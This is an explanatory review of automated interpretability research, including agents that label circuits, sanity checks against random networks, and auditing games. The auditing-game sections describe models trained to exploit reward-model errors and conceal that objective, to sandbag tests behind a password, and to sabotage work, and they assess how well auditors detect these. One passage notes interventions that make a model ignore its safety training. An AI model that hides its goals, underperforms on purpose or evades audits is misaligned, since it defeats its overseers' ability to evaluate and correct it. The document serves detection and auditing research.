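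### Grouping features by their response to test prompts

Birardi and Paulo group features by testing them on new sentences. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short probe prompts about them with similar grammar. For a question about who founded the company that makes the iPhone, the probes mention the iPhone, Apple and Steve Jobs in different sentences. The program records where each feature fires and applies fixed rules:

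- If a feature peaks on the same content word in at least 80 percent of the probes, it is a detector for that word. One such feature fires only on "iPhone".
- If it peaks on words such as "is" or "the", and is in layer 7 or later, it promotes an upcoming word. The program names it after a nearby content word, as in "Say (founder)".
- If it fires across much of the sentence, it represents a relationship.
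- Most remaining features represent a broader concept, such as the painter Edward Hopper.

Features with the same role and name form a group. Anyone can trace a decision back to the rule that produced it, which isn't possible when a language model does the grouping. Changing any of the four main thresholds by 10 percent altered at most 1.5 percent of the roles.

For the Dallas graph, the program placed 458 features in eight groups. These groups carry 53 percent of the influence from the prompt to the answer, compared with 30 percent for the human annotation. In the Dallas swap test, the human version worked almost as well as the program's but switched on only four features per attempt, compared with about 97.

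Birardi and Paulo then ran swaps on four kinds of question, trying to make the model give the answer to a different question of the same kind.

| Question | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
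| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

As in the Dallas test, the labelled groups benefited from several attempts with different combinations. With every group switched on at the default strength, the success rates were only 31, 7, 24 and 4 percent. But the gap for capitals and books is so large that the extra attempts are unlikely to explain it.

Failed swaps can also expose a wrong label. When the researchers tried to replace Windows with Oculus by switching on the "company" features, the model favoured "Rift", an Oculus product, over the founder's name. Those features evidently represented the product, and checking whether the label sounded reasonable would have missed the error. But swaps require a set of parallel questions with known answers, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a model that flatters its users or hides a goal.

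Apart from the swaps, the process takes 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on one GPU. According to an earlier post about the method, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, human input is limited to checking the list of concepts, but someone also had to set the thresholds and write a list of 87 English function words. On a French prompt, the program formed no valid groups until its developer added French words and made some manual corrections.

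### Asking a question about the graph

*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) answers questions about a graph instead of providing a labelled diagram. A person asks a question in ordinary language, such as whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features, and a team of AI agents follows connections through the graph to answer it. The agents need no special training. For each kind of task, they receive a "skill" (a set of written instructions) and tools such as feature steering.

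Tan and colleagues tested the system on finding irrelevant cues used by a classifier, uncovering knowledge that a model had been trained to conceal, and finding interventions that make a model ignore its safety training. They report that it matched or beat specialised methods that don't use the graph. These tasks are a better check than label scores because researchers can test the results directly, for example by seeing whether an intervention breaks the model's safeguards, instead of judging whether an explanation sounds right.

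This is the most accessible of the four systems for a layperson. The graph's contribution is less clear, since on some tasks the agents only matched methods that don't use a graph. A layperson can ask the question but may not be able to write the skill, and a new kind of question could need a new skill.

### What people still choose

All four systems automate steps that experts used to do for each graph, but people still make choices before and after the program runs.

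| System | Chosen in advance | Judged afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ADAG | The set of prompts, the pruning threshold, the number of groups and the properties of a good group | Which groups matter, and whether their labels fit the steering results |
| Patel, Zhang and Hu's program | The prompts, the pruning threshold, the grouping rules and the criteria for an interesting graph | Whether a selected graph shows anything new |
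| Probe prompting | The type of question, the concepts, the thresholds and the word lists | Whether a swap worked for the expected reason |
| Circuit Oracle | The question, the skill and the tools | Whether to trust the answer and what to do about it |

People can make many of the choices once, in advance, and reuse them for thousands of graphs, which sharply reduces the expert time needed per graph. The number of groups in ADAG is an exception. The researchers chose 64 for capitals, 20 for the medical prompts and 256 for addition, and had some idea of what to expect in each case. Someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour would know less about what to expect, and choosing too few groups could merge a dangerous mechanism with a harmless one.

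Reusing the choices also means a mistake in them affects every graph. The French failure was easy to notice because the program produced no usable groups, but the addition failure was harder to spot because the groups scored well. It was found because experts had already worked out by hand how models add. Without that work, readers could have mistaken the same labels for an explanation.

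## An agent set to repeat experts' circuit analyses

One way to test an automatic reader is to give it a case that experts have already explained, such as addition, and compare the two explanations. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) does this for six published circuits. Its agent did well, but the paper also shows that a good result on this test can be weak evidence of an agent's ability.

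The circuits consist mainly of attention heads rather than autoencoder features. An attention step contains several heads working in parallel, and each head determines which earlier tokens to read from and what to copy from them. Most attribution graphs don't explain this part of the model. The agent's task is still much like reading features, because it has to label each part and group the parts that play the same role. The problems come from using experts' answers as the standard, so they also apply to work on features, including ADAG's comparison with one expert on the Dallas graph.

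### What the agent did

| Task | Model | Parts of the circuit | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Name the recipient | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Choose a later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Complete an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Recall an object's colour | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Recall what is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

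In the recipient task, which researchers call indirect object identification, the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

The agent used Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. It received 20 prompts for the task and analysed one part of the circuit at a time. It could see which tokens an attention head attended to, convert the head's output into next-word probabilities (a method called the logit lens), and replace the head's output with its output on another prompt. In each round, it interpreted the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and chose experiments to tell them apart. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per analysis of a part. Claude then grouped the parts by their descriptions, without further experiments.

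One head in GPT-2 small attended to the recipient's name and promoted it as the next word. The agent tried other verbs, a third person, and companies in place of people. It concluded that the head picks out the person who isn't acting and works only for human names. This conclusion broadly agrees with the published role, "name mover". The agent also wrote that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", a claim that none of its experiments had tested.

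To score the agent, GPT-5 matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published descriptions for the same circuit. The agent was competitive with the experts, though it rarely agreed with them perfectly. The test is easier for some circuits than for others. The later-year circuit has only two published roles, so a random match would be right half the time. One role also belongs only to heads and the other only to MLPs, so a component's type is enough to identify its role.

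A simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed set of results for each part and asked for a description in a single pass, did about as well. Letting the agent design its own experiments brought no consistent gain. Either the experiments added little, or comparing final answers was a poor way to measure what they added.

### Published answers that were incomplete

One head in the Pythia circuit had the published role of attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 samples of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. The label is better described as partial than false, because 42 percent is too often to be an accident and the head may behave more regularly on the task's own prompts. But an agent that reported the irregularity would lose marks for disagreeing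 with the published label.

The box circuit has 40 "value fetcher" heads, which are supposed to attend to the object in the right box and copy it. On 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the correct object more than half the time. One head did so in 90 percent of cases and another in 2 percent. For five heads, the output pointed most strongly to a wrong object in more than half the examples. Four of the researchers had co-written the paper that labeled these heads, so they were partly correcting their own work.

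These results show that one description can cover very different heads, and an agent scored against that description gets no credit for noticing the differences. The published grouping may still be right, because a head can contribute to a group's function without showing the typical behaviour on every prompt.

### Right answers without an experiment

The agent's final descriptions scored about the same as the one-pass system's, but the agent had tested its ideas on new sentences and revised them, which the scores don't measure.

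A separate study, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), used 84 small circuits that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so each part's correct role is known. The study's agent, HyVE, has to plan and attempt an intervention to test each hypothesis. On 31 of the circuits, the study compared HyVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which used the same language model but had no set procedure.

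Both agents described the circuit's overall task correctly 76.7 percent of the time. HyVE always followed its testing procedure, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it worked out the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the network. HyVE described individual parts better, but someone who read only the task descriptions could not have told which agent had done the experiments.

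An answer inferred from a model's outputs may be correct, but it adds nothing to what the outputs already show. This kind of inference would also fail when examining the model's internals matters most, such as when the model behaves well on every example the agent sees.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that reruns the code behind interpretability research and tests whether the findings hold up. On 30 pieces of research, it found 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers had found, plus 51 that they had missed. It agreed with the reviewers more than 80 percent of the time, but only about 45 percent on average when it couldn't run the code. The reviewers were three of the researchers who built the agent, and each piece of research had only one reviewer, so their judgements may not be very reliable.

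### Answers the model already knew

The recipient circuit in GPT-2 small is one of the best-known results in interpretability, and Claude's training data evidently included descriptions of it. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads by layer and number, along with their roles. It correctly identified all three name movers and all four heads of another group, but added some wrong heads elsewhere. GPT-5, which scored the answers, also recalled parts of the circuit.

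The agent's normal work gave little sign that it knew the published findings. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, most of its descriptions didn't use the original paper's terms, and its answers were imperfect. For the box circuit, Claude said it didn't know the published findings, yet it guessed a broadly similar mechanism from one example. Because so few circuits have been studied well, a good guess can be mistaken for a discovery.

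This problem also arises outside interpretability. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that tests based on reproducing published research are especially vulnerable to it, because the papers are probably in the models' training data. The Dallas explanation has been public since 2025, so newer models may have learned it in training too.

To find out whether Claude was using the experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with shuffled versions:

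$$\text{result shown} = (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{original} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled}$$

At α = 0 the results are genuine, and at α = 1 they are fully scrambled. Both systems' accuracy on the recipient circuit changed little at lower noise levels but fell substantially once α passed 0.7. Claude was therefore not only reciting the paper, since scrambling the results would then have made no difference.

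This doesn't rule out that memory helped. Claude may have used the genuine results to match the roles it remembered to heads, and then been misled when the results were mostly false. The stable accuracy at lower noise levels is also hard to interpret, because a careful reader could recover the pattern from the noisy results without having seen the paper. Suppose a head gives the recipient's name, "Mary", a probability of 0.9, and shuffling moves the 0.9 to an unrelated word. At α = 0.6, "Mary" still gets about 0.36 and the unrelated word 0.54. The unrelated word changes from prompt to prompt, but the recipient's name keeps appearing.

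Testing agents on unfamiliar circuits is a cleaner solution, so Khan and colleagues left out the recipient circuit. They also tried HyVE on an arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B, described in a paper that one of them co-wrote and that came out after the agents' reported training cutoff. Human judges rated 8 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 10 descriptions as correct, but only 1 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, although Gemini had described the artificial circuits best. Artificial circuits with known answers prevent memorisation, but a good score on them may not carry over to an ordinary model. For the Llama circuit, people had to work out the reference answers by hand.

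### Swapping two heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a way to test groups without any published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's behaviour. One set of a head's weights (KQ) determines where it attends, and another (OV) determines what it copies. The researchers exchange each set separately and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change:

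$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1, h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1, h_2)}\right)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

Each head gets a silhouette score from these distances. If a head's average distance is $a$ to the rest of its own group and $b$ to the nearest other group, its score is $(b - a) / \max(a, b)$. For example, $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$ give a score of 0.33. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. A grouping's score is the average over all heads, which the table shows for five of the six circuits.

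| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Recipient, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronym | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colour | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Box | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups beat random ones every time, and so did the agent's on average. The swap test doesn't use the published answers, so this is good evidence that it detects something real. The test also distinguishes the experts from the agent, whose average score is lower on all five circuits. The agent's best run beats the experts on three circuits, but that compares the best of 15 attempts with a single expert grouping.

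For the colour circuit, even the experts' groups score almost zero, so either those heads don't form distinct groups or the test can't detect them. Swapping two heads that barely affect the output also changes little, which could make unrelated heads look alike. The test also doesn't measure whether the labels are right, so the score would stay the same if someone exchanged the descriptions of two groups.

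### Plausible findings in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain responses to human emotions. They had run so many statistical tests that some gave positive results by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have no learned mechanisms to find.

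One of its experiments trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but their results were statistically indistinguishable from those for 100 versions of BERT with random weights. A random network still gives each word its own consistent pattern of activity, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews.

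The paper's evidence on sparse autoencoders comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model then labelled a sample of features, and the researchers scored the labels, mainly with the fuzzing test. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and differed more for smaller models.

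Most features from the random networks fired on only one token or a few. A label such as "the word *river*" can be accurate for such a feature, but it describes the text rather than anything the network learned. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random input every time it appeared, and the label scores fell to near chance. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the label scores didn't reflect this. The researchers conclude that a high average label score can't show that autoencoders have found something in trained models, but they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing. The same kind of score also ranked careful expert labels below automatic ones.

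*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found a similar problem by randomising the autoencoder instead of the model. Versions with some parts fixed at random values, or held close to them, scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. They also worked about as well for editing what the model knows (0.73 against 0.72). One version let each feature's direction turn by as much as 37 degrees from its random start. That leaves a lot of room for learning, so that version's results are weaker evidence than they seem.

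Some measures do pass this kind of check. In tests on image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that scores based on matching features to concepts already annotated in the images dropped sharply when the autoencoder was untrained or the activations were random, while one common score barely changed. People can annotate images without expertise in interpretability, though it takes work.

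### Checks that need no expert

A program can compare any finding with what the same method finds in random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets this up as a standard statistical test. If $k$ of $B$ random networks score at least as high as the trained one, then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

If 7 of 100 random networks match the trained one, $p$ is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. If none of 20 match it, $p$ is 1/21, just under the threshold. Some simpler baselines, such as shuffling the labels, take very little compute even for large models. Passing the test shows that the finding depends on something the baseline lacks, but the description of the finding could still be wrong.

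An evaluator can also easily check for memorisation by asking the interpreting model what it knows about a circuit before giving it any evidence, then seeing whether false evidence changes its answer. A model that says it knows nothing may still be able to guess, as Claude did with the box circuit, so circuits with built-in answers are a stronger test.

Judging the result of an intervention does not require an expert if someone has fixed the expected outcome in advance, as in the Dallas swaps. But the result can still be misleading. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that untrained models achieved near-perfect scores on an intervention test using the recipient task. They scored this well because the method could use arbitrarily complicated rules to match the network to the proposed explanation. Restricting the method to simple rules avoids the problem, but it may then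 miss information that the model stores in a more complicated way.

Several explanations can also pass the same intervention. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate explanation for some small networks and found that multiple circuits could reproduce the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two parts, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Keeping only A or only B reproduces the behaviour perfectly, so neither test reveals that the network uses both. Setting either part to 1 when the input is 0 does reveal this, because the output changes. A program can run this test on every part of a circuit, but someone first has to realise that switching parts off isn't enough.

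## Human teams and agents searching for one hidden objective

A published circuit is a poor answer key if it is incomplete or if the agent has already read about it. In an auditing game, researchers create the answer themselves. A red team trains a model to have a known flaw, and a blue team has to find it without knowing how the red team trained the model. Auditing games are also closer to real safety work than explaining an attention head is, because the auditors don't know which behaviour they need to explain.

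### A model trained to please its graders

The game in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) is based on a weakness in how companies train chatbots. During training, a reward model, a second AI trained to imitate human judgement, scores the chatbot's answers. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot could learn to exploit them.

Anthropic invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even omelette recipes. The red team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on machine-written documents that described all 52 as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The resulting model also exploited the other five, as well as new ones that the researchers described to it during testing. Because the behaviours share only the model's learned belief that reward models favour them, this is good evidence that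 it had acquired a general objective of scoring well and not just 47 separate habits. At first the model readily admitted to this objective, so the red team also trained it not to reveal it.

### How three of the four teams won

Each team began with an open-ended investigation. Anthropic then told the teams about one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to find its root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a reader of the study, chrisg777, notes that only two of the teams could use sparse autoencoders. Sam Marks, one of the study's lead authors, told VentureBeat that such audits take teams of people "a few days".

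The three teams with weights and data found the objective, and the fourth did not. The winning teams made their breakthrough when they found the very small part of the training data that described the reward models' mistakes. They could then read the full list or ask the model for everything it knew about those mistakes. One of the winning teams had no autoencoders, so autoencoders weren't necessary. The fourth team lacked both weights and data, so we can't tell from its failure which one it needed, but the way the others won suggests that it was the data. Anthropic cautions that a real model's training data may not contain a few documents that explain what is wrong with the model.

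Ordinary prompting did produce clues. The model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the beginning of its reply, it sometimes continued by reminding itself not to mention reward models. Another technique asks the model to complete a description of "the assistant" written in the third person. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that 11.4 percent of the original model's completions revealed something about the reward models' mistakes. At that rate, 20 attempts would have a 91 percent chance of producing at least one such clue. An auditor who knew this technique might have come close to the answer without looking inside the model. But the technique almost never worked on the researchers' own version of the model, so it can't be relied on.

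### What the autoencoders added

The fastest success did involve an autoencoder. One researcher on the best-performing team found the crucial training data in 90 minutes by giving the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looking through the features that became active. One feature's top examples were training documents about the reward models' mistakes.

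A layperson could probably have labelled this feature, because the answer appeared in plain English in its examples. Choosing what to show the model and which features to examine was harder. According to a June 2026 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of the features concern only syntax or wording.

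Anthropic first thought that the autoencoder had extracted knowledge the model was hiding. Anthropic then tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. When given the same sentence as the query, semantic search found the incriminating documents just as well. The feature may have become active simply because the sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving badly.

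A second test was more favourable to the autoencoder. A semantic search for the chocolate omelette recipe returned only other recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward models' mistakes, and switching these on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. A search of the training data can't establish a causal link like this. However, the researchers who ran this test already knew the objective, so it doesn't show that an auditor would have picked those features out from the cooking ones.

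The original autoencoder also had an advantage, because its training data included the documents about reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the red team's training on Llama 3.3 70B and examined the result with a public autoencoder that had not been trained on those documents. One of the 20 most active features at the token that marks the assistant's turn fires where the model exploits a mistake, for instance by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. It also fires on the documents.

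In the original Llama, however, the same feature fires mainly on text about chemistry and technology, and sometimes on text about machine learning. An auditor reading a label based on ordinary text would have little reason to suspect the feature. Sheshadri and colleagues recognised its importance because they knew which behaviours the model had learned, and they are unsure whether finding it would have helped a team without that knowledge.

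### Agents in place of the teams

A person can play an auditing game only once because they can't forget the answer, but researchers can restart a language model as many times as they like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an investigator agent that searched for the same hidden objective. The agent could chat with the audited model, search the training data and use interpretability tools.

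The agent could do most of the reading tasks by itself. In one example, it used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. But it solved the hidden-objective game in only 13 percent of runs under what Anthropic considers realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and had an outer program combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent.

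If each run independently had a 13 percent chance of success, at least one of four runs would succeed 43 percent of the time, and at least one of ten 75 percent of the time. Combining many runs therefore worked about as well as making four independent attempts and always picking the right answer if one of them found it. Either the agents tended to make the same mistakes, or the outer program often failed to select a correct finding. If the program was the problem, a person who reviewed the agents' reports might improve the results considerably.

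The agent's success rate isn't directly comparable with the human teams' three successes out of four, because the teams had several people and possibly days to work. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar model. It sometimes lost track of a long investigation in a way that a person wouldn't, so it is an imperfect stand-in for human auditors.

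Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to the agent's wins. This result may only hold for models whose training documents explain their behaviour. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found that tools for reading activations did not help agents with a different task, predicting how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Researchers have since tried the hidden-objective task with tools that answer in plain language. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 56 models with various hidden behaviours.

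### A person reviewing an agent's evidence

A later game suggests that a person's review can matter a great deal. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts and a report on each model, looking only at behaviour and using no interpretability tools. Sam Bowman, who has the same role in Anthropic's real audits, then reviewed this material and identified all five models correctly within two hours.

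The agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged the relevant transcripts of the other two almost every time, but these warnings disappeared when it summarised thousands of results, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman found those two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

So the agent judged individual transcripts well but was poor at deciding which of them mattered. The harmless models in this game misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones, and with a better-behaved model for comparison, the agent's scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs. Because the red team hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, the game doesn't show how well the same audit would detect a model that conceals its aims.

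### Looking for models that underperform on purpose

The auditors searching for the hidden objective knew that something was wrong with their model, so the game couldn't measure how often they would accuse a harmless one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how often auditors make such false accusations. Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of ability, is a safety concern because developers use such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs.

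The red team, drawn from the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI, supplied two sandbagging models and three harmless ones. The sandbaggers performed better when given a password, which proved that they still had the ability. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. It then had another 80 person-hours when it could also train the models. The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

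| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It described Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only model fit for release. The team's percentages may overstate its confidence, because the rules required it to give a sandbagger at least 90 percent to win. The results don't prove the team was worse than chance, since someone flipping a coin for each model would get one or none right 19 percent of the time.

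The blue team's most telling mistake was about Yew, a copy of a small model that the team knew to be harmless, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The team expected a model of that size to be more capable, so Yew's ordinary failures looked deliberate. An AI agent that read transcripts for the team made a similar mistake with Baobab, treating a score of 49.9 percent on a science test as a sign that the model was aiming for a level that wouldn't arouse suspicion.

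Changing the prompt also misled the auditors. They expected sandbaggers to improve more than harmless models, but some harmless models improved just as much, even with prompts unrelated to the task.

Probes trained to detect deception did better. They gave Cedar high scores on many tests, more consistently than any other model. But harmless quirks in the models' writing also set the probes off, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict. Taylor and colleagues say a closer look at the words that set off the probes could have given the team more confidence. The team did catch one faulty probe, on Oak, when it told the model to underperform and the probe's score didn't rise.

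The most effective method was to train each model on a single correct answer from the test. This fully restored the abilities of both sandbaggers, although the blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges. It worked less well for telling the models apart, because it also raised Baobab's score on the science test by 10 percentage points. Developers could use this training to remove sandbagging without knowing which models are sandbagging, but they would need a correct answer to train on, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research.

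### Autoencoders after the sandbagging game

The blue team didn't use autoencoders because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, Taylor and colleagues applied a public autoencoder to the two sandbagging models. Some of the most active features had automatically generated labels about programming errors, hedging or refusal, which could suggest that a model was deliberately underperforming.

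Relying on these labels could also have led to a false accusation. The red team had made both sandbaggers from the original Llama model, which wasn't sandbagging and hadn't refused anything in the tests. Yet its most active feature during those tests was labelled "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request".

Taylor and colleagues were divided on whether autoencoders would have helped the blue team. Taylor and Bloom write in a commentary, *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, that their fairly quick look at the features may have left too much room for personal interpretation. The AI Security Institute is more positive in its summary for a wider audience, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, where it calls autoencoders useful but fragile. The detailed results support the more cautious view, because the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging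 when they examined the features.

### How much the games reveal about expertise

Three wins out of four give a standard 95 percent confidence interval of 19 to 99 percent for the true success rate. The sandbagging game had only one blue team, and the sabotage game had only one auditor. The teams in the hidden-objective game also had different tools, so the effects of skill and access cannot be separated.

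None of the games included untrained people, so we can't tell whether the 90-minute win required years of experience or just a sensible query and some patience. The auditors' failure to detect sandbagging doesn't show that experience is unhelpful, because untrained people might have done even worse. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the blue team cleared all three harmless models and caught one of two sandbaggers, so the difficulty of the models affected the result.

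The games also tested different skills. Taylor and Bloom describe finding a hidden objective as choosing among hypotheses, while detecting sandbagging means weighing evidence for a given hypothesis. An auditor could be good at one and poor at the other. A lucky guess can also lead to the right answer in the hidden-objective game, because the auditor can confirm it once the relevant documents turn up, but the sandbagging auditors had no such confirmation.

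Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts to repeat the games and get statistically meaningful results, which is one reason it turned to agents. Untrained auditors would be easier to find, and FAR.AI already has a public demonstration in which anyone can try to spot the sandbagging models.

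## AuditBench: do interpretability tools help an automated auditor?

Anthropic's agent had only one hidden objective to find, so its results could reflect peculiarities of that one model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours and gave an investigator agent a different tool each time to measure what each tool adds to ordinary conversation. Interpretability tools helped on the easiest models, but the most useful tools did not examine the model's internals.

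### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, and has one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation, while others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

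Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained transcript models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained document models on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

Many of the models then admitted the behaviour. According to an earlier summary by Sheshadri and colleagues, transcript models confessed on about 9 percent of test prompts and document models on about 51 percent. A model concealing a behaviour would presumably confess less, so the researchers also trained the models not to confess. A program elicited confessions from a model playing PRISM-4, and another model rewrote those replies to remove anything revealing. One training method, supervised fine-tuning, taught the models to imitate the rewritten replies. The other, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), also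 used the original confessions as negative examples, and its models confessed less often. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two kinds of training against confession make 56 models.

### Success rates with each tool

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Its instructions stated that PRISM-4 had a planted quirk. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then narrowed its findings to ten guesses. A run succeeded if a language model judged that any of the ten correctly described the quirk. Each tool's overall score comes from 896 runs, 16 for each model tested.

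The agent could always chat with the model, and three of the black-box tools gave it other ways to draw out text. Prefilling supplied the first words of the model's reply, user sampling had the model write the user's message instead of its own, and text completion had it continue raw text without chat formatting. Each also had a "scaffolded" version, in which a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and the agent got all the results at once. Petri, an automated auditing program from Anthropic, supplied summaries of conversations it had already held with the model.

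| Tool added to chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The plain versions did no better than chat alone, so the benefit came from trying many varied prompts. In user sampling, for example, the model that praises Anthropic's researchers tended to invent users who said they worked there, which gave the agent the context it needed. With the scaffolded tool, the agent found this behaviour in 14 or 15 runs out of 16 on the models given supervised training not to confess, while no white-box tool helped.

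Part of scaffolded text completion's lead probably comes from how the researchers trained the models. It succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs on document models with supervised training and 82.6 percent on those with KTO. Given its overall score, its success rate on the transcript models would be only about 31 percent. Continuing raw text is close to what the document models did in training, so the tool may partly be retrieving their training documents.

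The five white-box tools were autoencoder features, the logit lens, activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on the audited model's training.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change from adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
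| Transcripts | Supervised | Roughly none |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

Steering towards honesty did badly everywhere, which pulls these averages down a little. The other four tools average about 3 points above chat alone across all 56 models. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering were the strongest of these, while autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

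Black-box tools also struggled with the hardest models. On transcript models with KTO, 9 of the 12 tools scored below chat alone, and the best added only 2.1 points. White-box tools lost their value too, though one might have expected them to keep it because the training against confession had targeted what the models say. In the comments on a forum version of *AuditBench*, one reader found this very surprising and counted it as evidence against using interpretability for audits. Another agreed about current tools but thought much better ones might exist. The second view seems right, since five white-box tools are a small sample of the ways to look inside a model.

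### Filtering autoencoder features for an agent

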